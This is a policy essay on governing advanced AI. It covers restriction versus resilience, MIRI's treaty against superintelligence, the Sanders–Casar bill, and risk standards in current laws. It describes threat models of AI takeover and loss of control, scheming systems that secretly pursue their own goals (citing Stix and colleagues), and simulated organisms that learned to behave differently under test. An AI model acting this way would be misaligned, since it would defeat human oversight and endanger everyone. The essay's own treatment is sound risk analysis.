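Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If secrecy is the only protection, a stolen file or a cheaper way to train models could suddenly remove it. Restriction can also create weak points. In the 2000s computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar trouble if a few companies supply all the AI. Restriction would also make it harder for outside scientists to study the safety of the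 best models.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for premise 2 comes from software. For years anyone has been able to download tools that test programs for flaws far faster than a person could. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a standard part of security, so nobody had to ban them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes went less smoothly. When malicious software first began to spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

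They also point to encryption, which the US government tried to control because it could hide criminals' messages. Officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for the government to read private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed the code for one encryption method on T-shirts. Court rulings and policy changes eventually ended most of the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. In 2015 researchers found that the controls had left many websites vulnerable, because attackers could still trick them into using the weak keys once required for exports.

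This history is a good reason to be wary of restricting AI that finds software flaws, because defenders need such AI as much as attackers do. It applies less well to biology. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and millions of people had lawful reasons to want it. Far fewer have a lawful reason to want step-by-step help with smallpox, and the identity checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could let most of them get it.

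Kapoor and Narayanan's fear of state power is harder to dismiss. They call a government's action "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm and bypasses normal lawmaking. The next month, the US Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. The directive fits all three criteria fairly well. Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to every control. They regard limits on chip exports as modest, and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. But they want supporters of restriction to say where they would stop, including whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for each release or keep AI researchers from moving abroad.

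### Resilience also leaks

A security update protects only those who install it, and attackers can look for a hospital that hasn't. But a hacked hospital mostly endangers its own patients, whereas a pathogen stolen from one careless laboratory endangers everyone. Resilience therefore works best when harm grows with the number of successful attacks, and it helps less when a single attack could start a pandemic.

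Resilience also depends on governments that have neglected it. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat a common complaint that governments spend far too little on preparing for pandemics and similar disasters. In 2026 they added that the US federal government is bad at this kind of work, which requires legislators, many agencies and local organisations to cooperate over several years. They could find no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and audits. Restriction appeals to governments partly because a president can order it alone.

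A fair comparison would therefore set restriction as governments would actually enforce it against resilience as they would fund it. Demsetz's complaint about the nirvana approach applies to anyone who compares leaky export controls with an ideal public health programme. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments which fail to build resilience will end up taking drastic measures anyway, which will cost more and achieve less. That is a strong reason to start building resilience now, but it leaves open what a government should do if it starts late.

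Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience partly because it imposes no costs on AI companies. But then hospitals, schools and taxpayers have to pay for it, much as organic farmers pay for the strips of empty land that keep out their neighbours' pollen. A levy on AI developers, like the fee Denmark charged growers of modified crops, would move some of the cost to the companies that create the risk.

Scher and colleagues make the more basic objection that attackers may have the advantage for a while even if defenders win in the end, because AI could learn to break into critical systems before anyone has strengthened them all. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapons that nobody has thought to defend against.

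### The case for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, think that superintelligence would leave no survivors to adapt. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* quotes the main claim of their 2025 book, that if anybody builds one with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, set out a more cautious argument for a worldwide ban:

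1. Developers don't know how to give an AI system the goals they intend, so a superintelligence might well pursue others and kill or permanently disempower humanity.
2. Nobody could reverse that.
3. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system.
4. If only the careful developers stop, the others will overtake them.

Scher and colleagues don't need Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty for this, because they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and they cite surveys in which many experts give estimates of about that size. They want to stop well short of superintelligence because of premise 3, and to include every country because of premise 4. They guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years unless the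 two enforced it on everyone else.

The campaign group ControlAI, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, opposes a ban on new data centres in one country because companies could build elsewhere and foreign developers would carry on. When a single source is enough to cause the harm, a rule that moves the activity elsewhere can lose all its benefit.

### How a treaty would work

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition against superintelligence. It would have four main parts:

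- **Training limits.** A training run of more than 10²² arithmetic operations would need approval and monitoring, and one of more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that upper limit.
- **Chips.** Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Research.** Governments would forbid work on more powerful general AI, on training methods that need much less computation and on ways of evading the inspectors.
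- **Enforcement.** Members could punish violators with sanctions and, as a last resort, attack their data centres.

The limits on chips and training complement each other. If each chip performs a million billion operations a second, 16 of them will pass 10²² operations in about a week but will need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore easily break the reporting rule, but training a forbidden model would be slow. The drafters tolerate the smaller violation because they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence.

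That tolerance would not stay safe for long without the ban on research. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, inspectors will have to watch ever smaller clusters to get the same protection. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress at once.

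The drafters dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They concede that the treaty would also forgo useful AI, give up America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. But they argue that without it, between one and ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more.

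The treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) shares a weak point with the Chemical Weapons Convention: short-notice challenge inspections, which no member of the convention requested in its first 25 years. A council initially made up of the United States and China would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the treaty would let both countries use their own spies and satellites, and would place inspectors from each at the other's approved training runs.

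Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of any moratorium, because armed forces want exactly the abilities that would trigger a pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. To deal with a race for superintelligence, they propose that each superpower threaten to sabotage the other's project. But a state can only sabotage projects it knows about, so their plan, like the treaty, depends on good intelligence and a credible threat of force.

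### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval to deploy advanced systems. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders' office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

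Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is vague, because AI systems exceed people at some tasks and not others. The second describes the real danger, but a regulator could hardly test for it safely. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would be too late by then, so preventing disaster would depend almost entirely on the pause and the approvals.

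Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors unveiled it, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Opponents of such limits often object that China would keep developing the technology. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders's reply that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

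### Is AI like uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues, Sanders, and the drafters at MIRI all use nuclear weapons as a model. Governments that control plutonium and highly enriched uranium can control who gets a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reply that AI has no equivalent. In their view, a group of exporting countries can keep something from the rest of the world only if nobody else can supply it.

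Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. This supply chain is probably more concentrated than the world's supply of uranium ore. But Horowitz and Kahn note that smugglers already get advanced chips into China, that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A trained model can also be copied, unlike uranium. Horowitz and Kahn think that export controls gain time, and that governments should decide in advance how to use it.

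Toner's distinction settles part of this dispute. Horowitz and Kahn are right that restricting chips is a poor way to keep an existing capability from terrorists, because that capability gets cheaper each year. Restricting chips works much better against new frontier models, which take huge clusters to train, so a ban on superintelligence can rely on it at first. But a ban that lasts for decades also has to control a fixed capability as its cost falls, which is the same problem as with terrorists. The ban on research is meant to stop that fall in cost.

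The nuclear record is also weaker evidence for prohibition than its supporters need. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity has managed nuclear weapons fairly well for eighty years, and that another eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, so nine is an impressive result for partial containment. But if each new nuclear power had meant the end of the world, the policy would have failed long ago.

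Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that countries built bombs because bombs made them safer or more powerful, whereas a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, so no government that understood this would want one. They accept that a reckless leader might gamble on a 95 percent chance of great wealth and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they believe the real odds are far worse. The treaty would be much more stable if most governments shared their view of the danger. If a government did not, they would want the others to threaten force and use it if necessary. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but threatening a country that has nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous than threatening Iran.

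### What would change the answer

Much of the argument depends on whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some policies reduce one risk but increase the other. Open-weight models give defenders better tools and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but they could also make an out-of-control superintelligence more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards openness because they consider superintelligence speculative. They add that estimates of the risk have no sound basis because there is no record of similar events or precise model to calculate from.

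That is a good reason not to treat 10 percent as a measurement, but it doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero. The benzene case showed that regulators may have to act on rough estimates while better evidence is years away. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. This objection is much stronger against a decades-long ban on research than against a short delay. They themselves want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

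Enforcement could also become too intrusive to accept. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring ordinary people's computers would not be morally desirable, and doubt that it would even be possible. This partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where supporters of control would stop. But if research continued in secret and costs kept falling, governments would have to choose between monitoring those computers and letting the ban fail. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis leads to the same choice.

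If the danger is misuse, the best policy depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, which differs between fields. A company can send a software fix to every customer as easily as a hacker can copy an attack, so defenders mainly need to act quickly. A vaccine takes months to test and manufacture while the disease spreads. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a bioterrorist also needs materials and laboratory skill, and DNA screening, which Hendrycks and Toner also support, can make the materials harder to get. But screening might fail too, and a single failure could start a pandemic.

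The case for restricting access is therefore strongest in biology. Filtering training data also seems to work better for dangerous biology than for hacking skill, which defenders need anyway. A government could reasonably forbid publishing models that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, but allow models that find software flaws to spread once defenders have had time to use them.

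## Standards for imperfect control of advanced AI

Lawmakers who want to forbid publishing dangerous models have to decide how much danger is too much, and how sure anyone must be before a company may go ahead. A limit of zero would ban almost everything, since any capable model might help somebody do harm. But if a rule only has to do some good, a government can defend almost any gesture. There are at least five standards a government could use instead:

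| Standard | A control is good enough if |
|---|---|
| Numerical limit | the probability of a stated harm stays below a set figure |
| As low as reasonably practicable | the developer has taken every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes |
| Sufficient delay | a capability spreads only after defenders are ready for it |
| Prompt detection and correction | somebody finds and stops a failure before it does much harm |
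| Near-zero probability | an irreversible catastrophe is so unlikely that people could live with the risk indefinitely |

Two decisions show how differently these standards work. In the release case, a company wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers or, worse, at designing biological viruses. In the training case, a company wants to use its best model to help train a much stronger one. Outsiders won't use the new model for months, so the main dangers are theft and loss of control.

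### A numerical limit on risk

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can check this because they know how often pumps and sensors fail and can calculate how likely several are to fail together.

In the release case, evaluators can measure part of the risk. They might ask novices to attempt a laboratory task with and without the model, and find that it makes them ten times as likely to succeed. Suppose ten people a year try to make a pandemic virus, and the model raises each one's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The yearly risk of a pandemic rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. If a hundred people try, it rises from about 1 percent to nearly 10 percent, and nobody knows whether ten or a hundred is closer to the real number.

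A low failure rate is even harder to demonstrate for training. If testers run *n* independent tests and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. A developer can test a finished model many times, but it can't train a superintelligence three million times to see how often one escapes.

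The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a researcher who tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it.

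Risks also accumulate across projects. Ten training runs a year, each with a 1 percent risk, carry a combined risk of nearly 10 percent. The limit would therefore have to cover the whole industry, and someone would have to divide it among competitors.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law mostly relies on judgement instead of fixed numbers. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a fall of rock, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, the employer must prove it could not reasonably have done more.

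Suppose a machine guard would prevent £10,000 worth of injuries. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require it only if it cost less than that. Under the British rule, a factory would probably have to buy the guard at £15,000 but could refuse at £500,000.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses rough numerical boundaries for risk. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost any circumstances. It usually requires no further reduction when the risk is below one in a million. The duty to keep reducing risk matters most between these levels.

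In the release case, the rule would probably require a company to filter dangerous biology out of the training data and give defenders early access, since both are fairly cheap. It is less clear whether the company would have to keep the weights private. If a rival has already published a similar model, as DeepSeek had before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, one company's restraint removes little risk. But every developer could use this excuse, and together they would publish a lot that none of them needed to publish. A regulator can avoid this problem by judging precautions by what they would achieve if all developers took them.

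In the training case, if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a company could take every practicable precaution and still run a 10 percent risk of disaster. The British rule would forbid this only because of its upper boundary. OSHA's benzene limit had no such boundary, so it could leave an estimated risk of one death per 100 workers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a view of AI risk similar to the British rule. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a belief in "operational excellence". He agrees that careless developers would make the risk worse, but considers even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a rule requiring best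 practice would make companies more careful but still permit a catastrophe.

### Delay at least as long as defenders need

Suppose AI gains the ability to break into a type of computer that 900 hospitals use. The hospitals can replace these computers at 100 hospitals a month, so replacing them all will take nine months. Without any rule, attackers will get the ability in six months, when 300 hospitals are still vulnerable. If each vulnerable hospital suffers an average of $1 million in damage a month, attackers will do about $450 million of damage before the last hospital is safe.

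A rule that delays the spread by four months closes the gap with a month to spare. A one-month delay leaves a gap of two months and so fails the standard, but it still prevents more than half of the damage because it protects the hospitals during the month when most of them would have been exposed.

Now suppose that each month of delay costs the public and the developer $100 million in lost benefits:

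| Delay added | Gap left | Damage prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | $250 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| 2 months | 1 month | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 3 months | None | $450 million | $300 million | $150 million |
| 4 months | None | $450 million | $400 million | $50 million |

The one-month rule is worth having if it costs less than $250 million. In this example, it has a larger net benefit than the four-month rule that closes the gap. A two-month rule is best, although it leaves some hospitals exposed for a short time. Stigler's reasoning about inspectors applies here because the last month of exposure does less damage than it would cost to prevent.

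However, if the hospitals won't start replacing computers until an attack happens, an extra month only postpones the damage.

A short delay may do little good if one attack could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist group is waiting for an AI that can design a virus, and a vaccine will be ready in nine months. Without a delay, the group would attack in the sixth month. Delaying the AI by one month is almost worthless, because the group attacks in the seventh month and there is still no vaccine. A four-month delay could save millions of lives because the vaccine would be ready first. The shorter delay has some value if the group might never act. At a 4 percent chance of attack in each unprotected month, it cuts the risk from about 12 percent to 8 percent by shortening the unprotected period from three months to two.

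In the training case, the defenders are the researchers trying to make the stronger model safe, and nobody knows how long they need. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". According to Parekh's summary, his November plan proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks.

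These waits may gain less time than seems necessary. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waits to a published forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, both well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk. The forecast depends on one model of a process that nobody has observed, but the basic point is sound. Companies would continue their research during a wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker, so the wait would slow research only by the difference between the two.

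Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to any fixed slowdown. He compares AI companies to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing down does little to protect a driver who can't see the edge, so the driver should stop.

A wait that ends when researchers meet a safety target would partly answer this objection. Amodei's plan would similarly block the training or deployment of models that cross a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. This is a better standard than a fixed number of days, provided someone other than the developer decides whether the gains match.

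### Prompt detection and correction

After a company publishes a model's weights, quick detection of misuse can warn defenders, but nobody can undo the release. This standard therefore favours a trial period. A developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months, watch for misuse, and publish the weights only if it found little. The trial would miss attackers who waited for publication, so it would work best alongside direct tests of what the model can do.

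Correction is easier during training, because the developer can switch off its own computers. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that none of the newer bills it covers in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement.

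The newer laws focus on reporting. Under the Illinois law, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft. A company could therefore take two months to notice an incident and still comply by reporting it within the deadline. A stronger rule would also test how quickly companies notice incidents.

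Detection is much less reliable if the AI hides what it is doing, and it comes too late if the first sign of failure is a catastrophe. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that a company might unknowingly automate its research with a *scheming* system, one that secretly pursues its own goals. Such a system could influence its successors before anyone noticed. They recommend several layers of protection, including testing models for scheming before a company uses them internally and limiting which staff may use them.

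### Near-zero probability for irreversible harm

A small probability can still be far too high when everyone is at risk. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, and even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. A standard for this kind of harm therefore has to be much stricter than the British boundary for ordinary public risks.

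A near-zero risk standard is less strict than a zero-risk standard such as the Delaney Clause, which banned dyes whose risks were negligible. A rule against any conceivable AI catastrophe would similarly ban harmless software. A regulator could apply the near-zero standard only where tests or good scientific arguments show that a system may soon be capable of irreversible harm. The developer would then have to show that the harm was extremely unlikely.

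This standard would rule out releasing a model that could guide novices through making a pandemic virus, but it would not rule out releasing most models that help hackers, because hospitals can recover from a hacked computer.

A near-zero standard for training would probably stop any attempt at superintelligence for now, because no developer can reliably show that its system would be safe. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A near-zero standard would instead require a company to stop until it had good evidence that AI could be built safely.

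A long pause in AI could do serious harm by delaying medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that scientists learned to cure a few years later, and other patients could die during a similar delay. Their deaths would be irreversible, as extinction would be. But a delayed cure would still help later patients, whereas extinction would leave nobody to benefit from any cure. This difference justifies a strict limit on the training runs that might cause extinction, and much less caution about using existing AI in medicine.

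### What current laws and proposals require

California, New York and Illinois have the main American state laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

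None of the three laws sets a maximum acceptable risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but developers decide what probability of that harm is acceptable. A company could comply by publishing a framework that accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, if it described the risk honestly and followed its own plan.

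Legislators have considered tougher rules. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final law is closer to California's. CSIS also finds that, across the country, the strictest bills have failed and milder ones that resemble existing company practice have passed.

Illinois goes furthest. It is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The frameworks the law requires must also address risks from a company's internal use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), so the law covers at least part of the training case.

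The European Union's rules cover more models than the American states' laws do, and more kinds of harm, including violations of people's rights. A voluntary code of practice shows developers how to comply. Under the code, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them and does not proceed if a model fails them. The European Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model, which the American states cannot do.

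The proposals differ most in who could stop a model, and on what evidence:

| Law or proposal | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish a safety framework and report incidents; Illinois adds audits | No general power to block a model in advance |
| EU rules | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report incidents | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
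| Anthropic's leaked bill | Testing by evaluators who need no licence | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's November plan | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a waiting period | Government or licensed testers can block releases and training |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | None |

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

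The bill's test of imminent catastrophic risk is poorly suited to both cases. A published model might not help anyone make a weapon until a year later, when another developer has improved it. A training run might become dangerous only near the end. In either case, the government could have good reason to worry but be unable to show that disaster was imminent. Courts often require such proof before the state restricts someone's freedom. That is sensible for reversible harms, but if the harm is irreversible, the government may have to wait until it is too late to act.

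Amodei's November plan is much stronger, because testers could block a training run before it produced a dangerous model. He also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, whereas the leaked bill would have overridden some state laws. (Anthropic said that the wording on this was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.)

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is weaker than any of these. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Signatories promise to test where appropriate, but each decides for itself what is appropriate, so the promise is hard to break. Shared alerts could still help with detection.

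### Rules about management or approval in advance

The state laws are examples of *management-based regulation*, in which a government makes companies plan how to control their risks and then checks that they carry out the plans. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that this suits AI better than fixed limits do. A regulator who writes a detailed rule has to know in advance what the technology will do, and AI changes too quickly and has too many uses for that. For example, a regulator might forbid hiring software to use an applicant's race, but the software could still discriminate by using postcodes.

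Coglianese and Crum compare their approach to walking a dog on a lead. The dog can explore, but its owner has to keep hold of the other end. One of their examples shows how easily human oversight can lapse. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road. Its safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Similarly, a company with a safety team and an excellent plan can ignore both when a competitor is about to overtake it.

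Under *approval regulation*, companies may not sell a product until a regulator has seen the results of required experiments and approved the sale. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary essay by a political scientist who studies the US Food and Drug Administration, explains why this works for medicines. The regulator can identify the product, a particular molecule, knows which company makes it, and can observe the trials. It also has a fairly good idea of what might go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to estimate the probability. A drug company has a further reason to behave well because it will need the regulator's approval for its next drug.

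AI fits these conditions less well. Developers update their models often, and anyone can modify a published one. Some possible harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past cases. Carpenter adds that approval is more feasible when there are few producers. Few developers make frontier models at present, but more will be able to reproduce any given capability as the cost of doing so falls.

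Approval at the point of sale would also come too late in the training case. Korzekwa points out that a faulty brake doesn't endanger the public until the car is on the road, whereas an advanced AI might do serious harm while its developer is still testing it. Stix and colleagues found that in other industries, controls on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides often apply before a product reaches the market. For example, a laboratory working with a deadly virus must take precautions while it is still developing a vaccine.

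Management rules and approval requirements can be combined. Management rules are a reasonable minimum for every large developer, since they cost little and provide information. Requiring approval would be justified for publishing the weights of models with dangerous biological skills and for training runs that might lead to superintelligence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, similarly calls for government agencies to set hazard levels for models, like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and to require stronger safeguards at each higher level.

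### If nobody can measure the risk

Critics can object that all these standards depend on probabilities nobody knows. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law: governments that act early may be stuck with rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules, and recommends that the state build its capacity to check what companies report.

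This is a good answer when the harm in the meantime is tolerable. When the first failure could be irreversible, strict temporary control is safer, and the rule can include a date for review. Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which makes trying them less risky.

Regulators can also measure parts of the risk without knowing the total. They can find out how long hospitals take to install a security fix, how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and whether a hired team can steal a company's model weights. The delay standard has an advantage because it relies mostly on measurements like these.

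### Soft standards and strict ones

A soft standard can become an excuse for a weak rule. Almost any measure delays something or makes it slightly harder, so a company can almost always claim partial success. The law firm Akerman says the Illinois auditors will check whether developers comply with their own policies, which makes a developer that promises less easier to audit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of the law requires what major companies already claim to do. Such a requirement is useful because it stops companies from quietly abandoning a practice when it becomes expensive, but it doesn't show that the practice was adequate.

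Regulators can state in advance what a rule should achieve, by when, and what will happen if it falls short. A goal such as "Developers will take misuse seriously" is too vague to test. A testable goal would be that attackers will not have a particular capability before March, when 90 percent of hospitals will have replaced their computers. If the rule misses its goal, the government should have to strengthen it, replace it or explain why its benefits still outweigh its burdens.

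Strict standards may protect large companies from competition. Critics of the law Illinois passed said it harmed innovation and "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*). If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales, but 25 percent for one with $20 million. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using safety rules to gain an advantage, and Anthropic does have an interest in which rules Congress chooses.

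The state laws reduce this problem by applying their heaviest duties only to large developers. This works while only large companies can build dangerous models, but as costs fall, small companies will be able to build equally dangerous ones. Thresholds for the most dangerous skills should therefore depend on what a model can do rather than on the size of its developer. The government could pay for the tests, which would be far better than allowing a monopoly or exempting small companies that have pandemic viruses.

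### Evidence that a control is real

A safety framework is evidence only of what a company intends. The absence of a disaster does not prove much either. If the true risk of catastrophe were 26 percent a year, the world would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through ten years without one.

A regulator can learn more about a control by trying to make it fail than by reading the company's written policies. It could hire experts to steal a dummy file of model weights, smuggle a chip past an inspection or get forbidden advice from a model under a false identity. It could also stage harmless violations without warning the company's monitoring staff, and measure how long they take to notice. If they find 18 of 20 within a day, the monitoring probably works for violations of that kind, but if they find only three, it is inadequate.

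Outsiders need enough access to run such tests. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside companies and giving them much the same access as employees, which is the kind of access bank supervisors have. They should be able to publish bad results without the company's permission, and the company should not be able to dismiss them for it. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that independent auditors can check.

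A control should also change what companies do when complying hurts their business. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of restraint, because a delay can put a company behind its competitors. But Anthropic chose the length itself and describes its measures as experiments. The evidence would be stronger if an outside evaluator blocked a profitable release and the company complied.

A rule meant to gain time is best judged by what defenders do with that time. If open-weight models take ten months to gain a dangerous ability instead of six, researchers should check whether the rule caused the delay, perhaps by looking at how long models took to gain abilities it did not cover. They should also count how many hospitals have replaced their computers, because the extra four months achieve little if the same 900 hospitals are still vulnerable.
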